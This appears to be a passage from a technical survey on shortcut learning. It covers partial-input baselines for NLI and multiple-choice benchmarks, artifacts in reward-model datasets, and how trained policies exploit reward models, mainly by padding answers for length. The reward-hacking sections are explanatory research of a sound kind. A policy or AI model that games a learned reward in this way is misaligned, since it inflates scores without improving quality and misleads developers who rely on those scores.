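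## Do current language models still exploit benchmark shortcuts?

BERT and RoBERTa learned their shortcuts from training examples written in the same style as the benchmark's test items. Researchers now usually give a language model instructions and a test item without training it on the task, so it has less chance to learn the habits of one group of annotators. But its pretraining data may include the benchmark itself, which would give it another way to score well without doing the task.

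*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) examined both shortcut use and memorisation by deleting every noun from NLI items. The premise "The woman bought a ticket at the station" would become "The bought a at the", and the hypothesis "The woman did not buy a ticket" would become "The did not buy a". In earlier experiments, people found many such items difficult or impossible to label, but a model can still use the "not" as a cue.

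To compare models of different strength, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

*R* = 100 × (*a*′ − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *a* is accuracy on the original items, *a*′ is accuracy without the nouns, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 87.8% on the original items and 72.8% without nouns. Its advantage over guessing fell from 54.5 to 39.5 points, so *R* is 72%.

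| Model | *R* on MultiNLI | *R* on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on NLI data) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly kept 36–72% of its advantage on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. Model size made little difference to the share kept. The two OLMo 3 models were trained on the same data and kept almost the same share on MultiNLI, although the larger one scored 10 points higher on the original ANLI items.

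Deleting nouns also changed how often the models chose each label. DeepSeek gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI items without nouns, compared with 52% of the originals. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest, which raised DeepSeek's *R* on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%. They could not apply the correction to Mistral, so its *R* of 36% may be too low.

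Grok was the exception and kept about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Perhaps reasoning before answering makes a model less dependent on the cues in MultiNLI. But this result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, also without the correction.

### Memory or shortcuts?

MultiNLI has been online since 2017, so a model might recognize its items even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

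- They hid a word that appeared nowhere else in the item and asked Qwen to guess it. It was right 29% of the time on MultiNLI and 27–34% of the time on the three rounds of ANLI.
- They measured how probable the models considered the rarest words in each item, since a model should find text it has seen before less surprising. The larger OLMo model found the first two rounds of ANLI the most familiar, probably because their passages come from Wikipedia.
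- They searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI. They rarely found the hypotheses of either benchmark.

The models did not hold up better on ANLI, as they should have if familiarity were protecting them. They also held up no better on items whose premises were in the training data than on other items in the same benchmark.

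These checks could have missed paraphrased copies, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built 368 sentence pairs that no model could have seen. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026, and had two other language models write most of the hypotheses in two styles. For one style, these two models received MultiNLI's instructions and some of its examples. For the other, the instructions ruled out familiar cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without the cues. The remaining 52 pairs combine sentences from two versions of the same Wikipedia article.

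| What was left of the new items | *R*, MultiNLI style | *R*, without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were missing, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the items in MultiNLI's style than on the items without that style's cues. Grok kept 50% on the MultiNLI-style items and 42% on the others. All seven models that saw only the nouns and verbs showed the reverse, as we would expect if they had been relying on words like "not" and "no". Memorization cannot explain either result, because the items were new.

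Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that shortcuts, rather than memorization, explain why models do so well on damaged MultiNLI items. The new items support this, although most had only one annotator and the two styles also differ in length. But the familiar cues probably explain only part of the gap between MultiNLI and ANLI. Most models kept far more of their accuracy on the new items without those cues than on ANLI, which also requires harder inferences. Memorization may still have helped models available only through an API, such as GPT-4o, on MultiNLI, since these models, unlike the OLMo models, did not keep more of their accuracy on items that a classifier could label from the hypothesis alone.

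All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the new items with intact sentences and no cues. These models can use a shortcut, but they can also do the task without one, whereas BERT failed when its shortcut stopped working.

### Answering without the question

Many current benchmarks are multiple choice, where a partial-input baseline is given the answer options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on held-out questions from each benchmark.

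| Benchmark | What it tests | Options only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | common sense | 93% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 87% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | resisting common misconceptions | 83% | 50% |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 51% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 41% | 10% |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 39% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level knowledge | 34% | 10% |

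Some of the cues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy and gives ten numerical options. Nine have the unit J/K, and the correct answer is 0 with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and is much longer than the others.

Attempts to improve a benchmark have sometimes made the problem worse. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo added wrong options to MMLU's questions, raising the number of options from four to ten. This should have made guessing harder, but a classifier trained on the options did slightly better than on MMLU. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen partly because models did less well on it when prompted with only the options. Such a classifier did even better on it than on the full HellaSwag.

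These scores show that the options contain cues, but not that the models people test on these benchmarks use them. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options without the special training and 41% with it.

### When is that a flaw?

Larger models can do well from the options alone without any such training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a grade-school science test where guessing would score about 25%.

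To find out how, the researchers read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote before answering ARC items. Some explanations relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model noted that only trees are renewable, guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource, and chose trees.

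When the model's explanation included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered wrongly. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that guessing the question led to the right answers. Some of it would arise anyway, because a model that chooses aluminum is unlikely to have guessed that the question was about renewable resources. A model could also choose trees for some other reason and then think of a question to fit.

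The explanations did pass some checks of their faithfulness. For example, when Balepur and colleagues duplicated the correct answer or replaced an option with "banana", the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. The researchers treat the explanations as "soft evidence" of how the models reached their answers.

If the explanations are even roughly accurate, a high options-only score does not by itself show that a benchmark is flawed. A model that guesses the question about trees still has to know which resources are renewable, which is the sort of knowledge ARC tests. It also has to know how people write exams, which ARC is not meant to test. Even when the options do contain a giveaway, a model may ignore it once it can see the question, much as Srikanth and Rudinger's NLI model used the premise when it had one.

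A model may also not need part of the input because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five models on BioASQ, a set of medical yes-or-no questions that come with passages of evidence. Without the passages, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the models were probably using medical knowledge rather than cues in the wording.

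### Finding and removing the cues

Some researchers now check for artifacts as they build a dataset. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces NLI items about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two language models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy across the labels) of 77–88% when given both sentences and 21–29% when given only the hypothesis. A classifier trained on the hypotheses might still find cues that these models missed, as happened with GoldenSwag.

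In *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for checking existing benchmarks, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish models' use of superficial cues from good guesses about the question. They showed three language models only the answer options and had them choose an answer and guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if most of the models answered correctly and the guessed question did not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items correctly from the options, but only 6% of the items counted as having shortcuts. Across 12 benchmarks, removing all the items with shortcuts left the ranking of ten language models unchanged.

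The 6% probably understates the problem, because an item can have both a guessable question and a giveaway in the wording. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found many such giveaways in the two-option version of TruthfulQA. Their classifier used only six simple features of each answer, including its length and its numbers of negations and hedging words, and identified the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. Negation was the most useful feature, which is partly legitimate because many of the questions are about misconceptions and the true answer is often a denial.

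HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, was much worse. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Given one random answer of each kind, the same type of classifier would rank the accurate one higher about 97% of the time.

To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the pair of answers that most reinforced the cues and then retrained the classifier. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting examples might reverse a cue. Retraining guards against this because the classifier would detect a reversed cue too. Finally, Namjoo and colleagues restored any pairs they could without making the cues useful again. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier scored 52.2% on them.

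They then trained classifiers to recognize true answers from nine language models' internal representations of the text, using either the full set or the cleaned one. They tested these classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on a random subset the same size as the cleaned set did not help. Cleaning clearly improved five of the nine classifiers on the new pairs and made no significant difference to any of them on ordinary questions. It therefore reduced reliance on the shortcut, but not always enough to make the classifier useful when the cues were misleading.

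Such cleaning covers only the cues on the researchers' list. Using a language model to find the easy items needs no list, but the result depends on the model. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, applied this method to 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exams for appellate judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options for each question, eight times in random orders, and removed the items it got right at least five times, leaving 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%.

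Ovcharov checked whether the models favoured a letter that was often correct. Such a preference explained the 29.2% scored by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "A" 92% of the time, but not GPT-5.6's score. Memory did not seem to explain the stronger models' scores either. Gemini could reproduce some of the exam's wrong options almost word for word, but it did no better on those questions than on others.

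Part of the stronger models' advantage may come from knowing the law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of Ukraine's civil code. Someone who knows the code could choose it without reading the question, so the item tests legal knowledge but not whether the person can apply it to the question. Weaker models may not know enough to recognize such a cue.

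Changing the format may work better than deleting items. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes mixing the options from neighbouring questions into one list, so that a model has to work out which answer belongs to which question. Chandak and colleagues remove the options, so the model writes its own answer and a second model decides whether it matches the correct one. On mathematics problems, even a small second model agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while multiple-choice results for the same problems scored only 0.26.

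However, more than half of the questions Chandak and colleagues examined in two other benchmarks were unsuitable for this method, because they were too vague without the options or had several correct answers. The researchers also did not test whether a model could learn to fool the second model, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

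## Do reward models learn artifacts of the same kind?

Developers train a reward model on a fixed set of labelled examples, much as McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, so it can learn quirks of its dataset even if the language model it started from could work without relying on them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this happens often, although it is harder to say when relying on a quirk is a mistake.

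### Scoring answers about an image without the image

The closest match to hiding the premise comes from reward models that score answers about images. Each preference pair has an image, a question and two answers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three datasets that differ in where the labels came from:

- **VLFeedback:** GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, judged the answers.
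- **POVID:** the dataset's makers took standard answers and inserted false details to produce the rejected ones.
- **RLHF-V:** people corrected the mistakes in a model's answers, and the corrected version is the preferred one.

They then removed the images, either from the test alone or from both training and testing. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
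|---|---|---|---|
| Image in training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Image in training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No image in either | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Models that never had the images lost only 1.2 points on average. The middle row is more revealing because it shows the ordinary reward models, which were trained with the images and still lost only 2.8 points when tested without them.

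Doing well without the image can be legitimate, because some answers have faults that are clear from the text alone, such as ignoring the question. This justification is weak for POVID, where the rejected answers are wrong because they misdescribe a particular image.

Li and colleagues also tested each ordinary model on the other two datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
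|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% on their own datasets and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID scored perfectly on that dataset but slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Dataset size was not the main reason for the differences. A model trained on only 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on all of them.

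POVID's artifact arises because its makers produced the rejected answers by inserting false details, which often added description that the question did not ask for. An altered answer to a question about a car's colour might also mention a dog beside the car. A model can learn that unrequested description means a bad answer, without checking the image for a dog. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded the two answers in one such pair, the reward model no longer preferred the right one, with or without the image. FN+ had a similar problem in NLI, where many of the non-entailments could be identified by their bad grammar.

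Length may partly explain the 47.8%. The preferred answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a model that learned from POVID to prefer shorter answers would often be wrong on RLHF-V. But length was not the only cue, because text-only models kept most of their accuracy on the datasets they were trained on after Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs for length.

### Measuring and reducing the reliance on text

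To measure how far the ordinary models depended on cues in the text, Li and colleagues used a split similar to Gururangan and colleagues' easy and hard examples. They took a text-only model trained on one dataset and divided another dataset's pairs into those it got right and those it got wrong. The drop in the ordinary model's accuracy from the first part to the second, which they call shortcut-failure degradation, ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

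As with the hard NLI examples, some of this gap would probably exist without any shortcut. The two models also started from the same weights and learned from the same pairs, so they are likely to share mistakes for other reasons. Better evidence comes from what happened when Li and colleagues discouraged the shortcut. They trained an ordinary model and a text-only model side by side, and multiplied the ordinary model's penalty for each pair by a weight:

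weight = *L*ₜ / (*L* + *L*ₜ)

Here *L* is the ordinary model's penalty for the pair, −log σ(gap) from the Bradley–Terry model, and *L*ₜ is the text-only model's penalty. Suppose the ordinary model is undecided about two pairs, so its penalty is 0.69 for each. On one pair, the text-only model scores the right answer 2 points higher, so its penalty is 0.13 and the weight is about 0.15. On the other, it scores the wrong answer 2 points higher, so its penalty is 2.13 and the weight is about 0.75. The pair with the misleading text therefore counts about five times as much. Developers can discard the text-only model after training.

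This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy on the models' own datasets would have chosen the models that were less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

The difference also mattered when Li and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of helpfulness about images, answers scored 73.3 without any selection. Selecting with the ordinary model trained on POVID lowered the score to 69.6, while selecting with the reweighted version raised it to 73.8.

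### Half a response

Most reward models score only text, but researchers can still hide part of the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the end of every response in a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The table gives the models' overall scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
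|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Training on half of each response worked about as well as training on all of it. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the result is not limited to text generated by language models.

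The apparent gains from cutting responses deserve little weight, because the overall scores combine large gains and large losses. Halving Skywork's responses lowered the chat score from 80.7% to 73.2% and raised the reasoning score from 70.4% to 77.7%. RLHFlow's reasoning score rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, which is hard to explain by anything the model could have learned from seeing less of each response.

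Like other partial-input baselines, this one does not show that the first half contains an artifact, or that a reward model trained on full responses ignores their endings. A response that starts well usually continues well, so a teacher could often tell which of two essays was better after reading only the first half of each.

But training on these datasets seems to do little to make a reward model use the end of a response, and a benchmark like RewardBench would barely show whether it does. A model that ignores endings could miss an error in the last line of a proof. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve scores while moving models further from what people value.

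### Recognizing the writer

Preference datasets often compare responses from different language models, and people prefer some models' responses to others'. A reward model could therefore do well by recognizing a popular model's style.

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could predict people's preferences without seeing what they had judged. They used EmoPrefer, in which people watched a video and chose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it, each written by a different system. Given only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the systems, the classifier scored 65.8 on 1,625 pairs, where guessing gives about 50. A judge with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same labels with the text, video frames and sound, scored 66.8.

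The larger judge was not given the systems' names, but it could have inferred them from the descriptions. Another simple classifier used a description's words to identify which of seven systems had written it, and was right 99.5% of the time. The systems' success rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Always choosing the system with the better record would agree with the human label on 66% of the pairs. On the pairs where that rule disagreed with the human label, the trained judges still chose the system with the better record 63–80% of the time.

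This resembles BERT's failure on HANS, but it is weaker evidence of a bad rule. The right answers in HANS are certain, whereas only one person labelled each of these EmoPrefer pairs. That person may have been careless with some of the pairs that go against the record, and a judge that had studied the video closely might also choose the usual winner in those pairs. One model with no training on the labels did so 64% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that a judge can reach current scores without checking either description against the video. They do not claim that people's preferences are only about style.

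### What reward models memorize

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) looked for such cues in two datasets of ordinary conversations with chatbots. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, while in Community Alignment a single model wrote them all.

They wanted to separate the preferences that a reward model can predict from those it gets right only after seeing them in training. For each dataset, they trained the same small model (1 billion parameters) on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. A pair's memorization score was the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the person's actual choice, minus the average for the other five. For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.5. They kept or removed all of a user's pairs together, so that no model could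 learn a user's taste from some pairs and apply it to the rest.

They then had language models label 84 features of every response, such as complexity and politeness. These features, together with information from the datasets, including which model wrote each response and facts about the users, explained 52% of the variation in how well the reward models did on unseen PRISM pairs, and 38% for Community Alignment.

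In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each response influenced the reward models most. They favoured some models over others, broadly in line with people's preferences. They did much worse on unseen pairs where a person had preferred the response from the lower-ranked model, but did better on such pairs after training on them. They seem to have learned which models generally write good responses and then memorized the exceptions.

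Length followed the same pattern. The reward models could predict preferences for longer or more complex responses well, but mostly had to memorize preferences for simpler ones. Some of these memorized preferences were for one-word responses. In PRISM, the models also readily learned to favour responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize preferences for refusals.

On Community Alignment, the reward models did especially badly on unseen pairs from people whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or their topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. So it is hard to tell whether the reward models did badly because of these people's tastes or because of something about how the second wave was run.

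These findings are associations, so they don't prove that the features caused the reward models' choices. The estimates are also noisy because there were only five held-out models per pair. A smaller experiment with a model three times the size gave similar results, but many reward models are far larger.

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing reward models on writers and groups of users absent from the training data. An ordinary held-out test on PRISM would not do this, because the same 21 models wrote the responses in both the training and test data.

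### Cues in a test of reward models

A separate benchmark can avoid the training data's artifacts and still have its own. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, made mostly from unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six subsets, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones for each question.

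*UNMASK* used an automated search that had found word overlap and negation in MultiNLI, and the search also found many surface features in RewardBench 2 that predict whether a response is right. It measures the strength of each feature with an odds ratio, which would be 1 if the feature had nothing to do with being right. In the safety subset, 89% of the responses containing words like "sorry" or "apologies" were right, which is odds of about 8 to 1. The odds ratio was 25.5, meaning that these odds were 25.5 times the odds for responses without such words. This implies that about 24% of the responses without such words were right.

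| Subset | Feature of the response | Responses with the feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | words such as "sorry" | 89% right | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% right | 22.7 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | more than 300 words | 82% wrong | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | 81% wrong | 6.1 |
| Factuality | section headings | 47% right | 2.8 |

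The percentages can mislead because three quarters of all responses in these subsets are wrong. Long responses in the Focus subset are wrong 82% of the time, which is only a little more often than average, but the odds ratio implies that only about 42% of the shorter responses are wrong.

This cue probably comes from the way Malik and colleagues made the Focus subset. They had a language model slightly rewrite each question and used answers to the rewritten questions as the wrong responses. These answers were apparently longer and had more bullet points. A reward model could therefore do well by scoring short, plain answers higher, regardless of which question they answered.

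The apologies in the safety subset are less clearly an artifact. Each question there has one response that declines the request and three that comply, so refusal words mark the right response by design, and a good reward model should recognize a refusal. But a reward model that always preferred refusals, even for harmless requests, would also get a perfect score. The strongest feature in the benchmark combines a refusal phrase with a question about personal information. Its odds ratio is 161, though the exact figure means little because an odds ratio grows without limit as the exceptions disappear.

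The search found nothing in the subset on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The instruction varies from question to question and a program checks whether a response follows it, so a fixed feature of the response is unlikely to reveal which response is correct. The top reward model listed by Malik and colleagues scored 66.3% on this subset, compared with 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on safety. Cues may have inflated the higher scores, but precise instructions may also be harder to judge. *UNMASK* did not test any reward model on RewardBench 2, so its results show which cues were available but not whether models used them.

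### When is a preferred feature an artifact?

One feature the search found was the name of a Harry Potter house, which was associated with correct answers in the subset of questions that have several correct answers. Presumably one of the questions asked for a house, in which case the "artifact" is a correct answer.

Deciding which features belong to the task is harder for preferences than for NLI. An NLI label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so the length of the hypothesis is irrelevant. Preference labels record people's choices, so if people like long answers with headings, a reward model that favours length and headings has correctly learned part of what they like.

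Whether a reward model is wrong to score longer answers higher depends on what developers want the score to measure. Suppose an annotator prefers the longer of two answers to a medical question because it looks thorough, but the extra paragraph is wrong. A reward model meant to predict the annotator's choices should score the longer answer higher, while one meant to predict what the annotator would choose after talking to a doctor should score the shorter answer higher. The label is the same in both cases, so developers cannot tell from the dataset which model is right.

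POVID is a clear case because its labels are explicitly meant to show whether an answer is true of the image. A model that penalizes unrequested description is not judging that, however well it predicts the labels. Malik and colleagues likewise chose accuracy over human preference for RewardBench 2, because preferences are subjective. This makes mistakes easier to define, but it leaves out matters of taste, such as tone, that developers also use reward models to judge. The choice may have little effect on which models score best, since scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on a benchmark of human preferences across 17 reward models.

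Length in PRISM is a less clear case. Verhoeven and colleagues call the reward models' reliance on length overgeneralization because the models err when people prefer a shorter response. But suppose people choose the longer response 60% of the time and a model cannot tell what else they care about. The model will be right most often if it always chooses the longer response, even though it will get every exception wrong. Those errors would show that it had not learned when people want a short answer, but not that it should have ignored length.

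Recognizing which model wrote a response helps predict labels in PRISM, since people like some models' responses more than others. It helps much less in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes all the responses and the reward model has to tell the better ones from the worse ones. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did worse when the same language model had written both responses. A cue can therefore be legitimate for predicting a dataset's labels and still be an artifact for the developers' purpose.

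Eisenstein's pizza example suggests investigating such cases by changing the feature and checking whether the right answer changes too. *UNMASK* applied its own editing test to two sets of movie reviews, in which words like "bad" and "worst" strongly predicted the label. Removing such words moved BERT's predictions by less than a percentage point on average, so the model evidently did not need them to recognize a negative review.

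The same test is harder to run on a reward model, because somebody has to judge whether the edited response is still as good. To test for a length bias, a researcher could pad a response with repetition and ask people to compare it with the original. If they prefer the original but the reward model scores the padded version higher, the model has predicted their preference wrongly. If they prefer the padded version too, the model has learned their preference correctly, and a developer who wants something else will need different labels.

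## Can a policy exploit an artifact without leaving the region where the reward was checked?

A reward model that scores nothing but length can still look good when developers check it. Suppose that in the answers they use for the check, length and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. If we measure both in standard deviations, answers that are 1 longer than average are typically 0.8 better than average. The reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever the longer answer is also the better one, which happens with probability

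1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.795

It therefore agrees with people's true preferences on about 80% of held-out pairs.

A policy trained against this reward model then learns to add one standard deviation of padding to every answer, and its reward rises by one standard deviation. Quality does not improve, because the padding adds nothing. Developers would still expect an improvement of 0.8 standard deviations, because answers one standard deviation longer were better by that amount in the checked data.

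### Three meanings of "in distribution"

Whether the policy has left the validated region depends on what has to stay the same.

| What should stay familiar | Does it, after the padding? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | Almost always | Look for outliers among single answers |
| How often each feature occurs | No, average length has risen | Compare averages over many answers |
| How features relate to quality | No, long answers are worse than they used to be | Have people judge the new answers |

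Individual padded answers look normal, since the typical one is longer than only 84% of the checked answers. If developers flag every answer more than three standard deviations from the checked answers' average length, they flag about 0.3% of answers before the padding and 2.3% after it.

The change is obvious in averages. The average length of 100 answers normally has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a rise of 1 gives a *z* of 10, which is practically impossible by chance. But a policy can also produce longer answers by improving. Suppose it writes four answers to each prompt and keeps the longest. Its answers are then on average 1.03 standard deviations longer than the mean, which is almost the same as the padding policy's. But their quality also rises by 0.82 standard deviations, because choosing among ordinary answers preserves the link between length and quality.

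A KL penalty would not separate these two policies either. If we count only the change in length, the policy that pads has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the starting policy, and the one that keeps the longest of four has 0.64. The penalty is therefore slightly larger for the second policy, the one that improved.

Developers also can't require every feature to appear in the policy's outputs exactly as often as before. On a fixed set of prompts, the average reward can rise only if the policy produces more of something that the reward model scores highly. A rule against any such change would block real improvements along with padding.

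That leaves the link between length and quality, which developers can check only with new judgments of quality. If people judged 100 padded answers perfectly, the average quality would be about 0, whereas the old link predicts 0.8. The gap is eight standard errors, so a small sample would be enough. If people judged pairs of answers instead, developers would have to compare padded answers with answers from the starting policy. The reward model scores the padded answer higher in 76% of such pairs, although the padded answer is better in only 50%. If both answers came from the padding policy, developers would see no decline in the reward model's accuracy, because the padding adds the same length to each answer and the model still ranks 80% of pairs correctly.

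### What a low error guarantees

The padding example uses a crude reward model, but a much more accurate one can also produce a bad policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) measure a policy by its *regret*, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that if every possible response has some chance of appearing in the training data, a low enough average error on the training distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are training distributions on which a reward model with an error that low can still lead to high regret.

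Suppose one training answer in 1,000 is harmful and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives these answers 1. It scores all the others correctly, and the best of them earn 0.9. Its average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward will write only harmful answers and get a true reward of 0. To rule this out, developers would need an error below 0.001, and rarer harmful answers would require an even lower error. Ordinary language allows so many possible answers that a guarantee based on average error is of little practical use. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with penalties like the KL term.

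In this proof, the policy causes harm by moving to answers that were rare in the training data. The padding policy doesn't need rare answers to cause harm, but its reward model makes many more mistakes. In both cases, accuracy on the original data is the wrong measure. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that developers should care about the true reward of the policy that a reward model produces, not only the reward model's prediction error on reference data.

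Collecting more of the original data does not solve this. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, so it need not approach the right values however many labels it gets. The paper proposes reweighting the old responses, but that would not help with the padding. If the original data contained no padded answers, reweighting would mostly give more influence to long answers that were good.

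### How much of the reward gain was length?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that real policies gained much of their reward from length, and cites the NLI artifacts as an earlier case of the same problem. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three preference datasets. They sorted each policy's answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group, so any gain that remained could not be due to a shift towards longer answers.

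| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

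WebGPT's annotators preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons. If length and quality were jointly normal, that rate would imply a correlation of about 0.18 between them. The reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so the model seems to have exaggerated a weak pattern in the labels.

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few of WebGPT's answers from before and after training were of similar length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three times the KL penalty. WebGPT answers then averaged only 120 tokens, and the reward rose by 0.20 instead of 0.82. The stronger penalty reduced the amount of exploitation, but about 85% of the smaller gain still came from length.

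On Stack, the final answers averaged 257 tokens, close to the average of 236 in the preference data, yet length accounted for nearly half of the gain in reward.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, language models simulating human annotators preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the policy trained on the length formula did one point better than the one trained on the reward model. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, so these figures may overstate how much either policy improved.

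But these policies probably did more than pad their answers. The WebGPT policy trained on the length formula wrote only 118 tokens on average. When the researchers had the starting policy write eight answers and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Something other than length must have made the trained policy's answers more appealing. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers by discouraging repetitive filler, which the starting policy would rarely write. A reward for length can therefore produce some useful content, unlike the reward in the padding example.

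### An update that users liked

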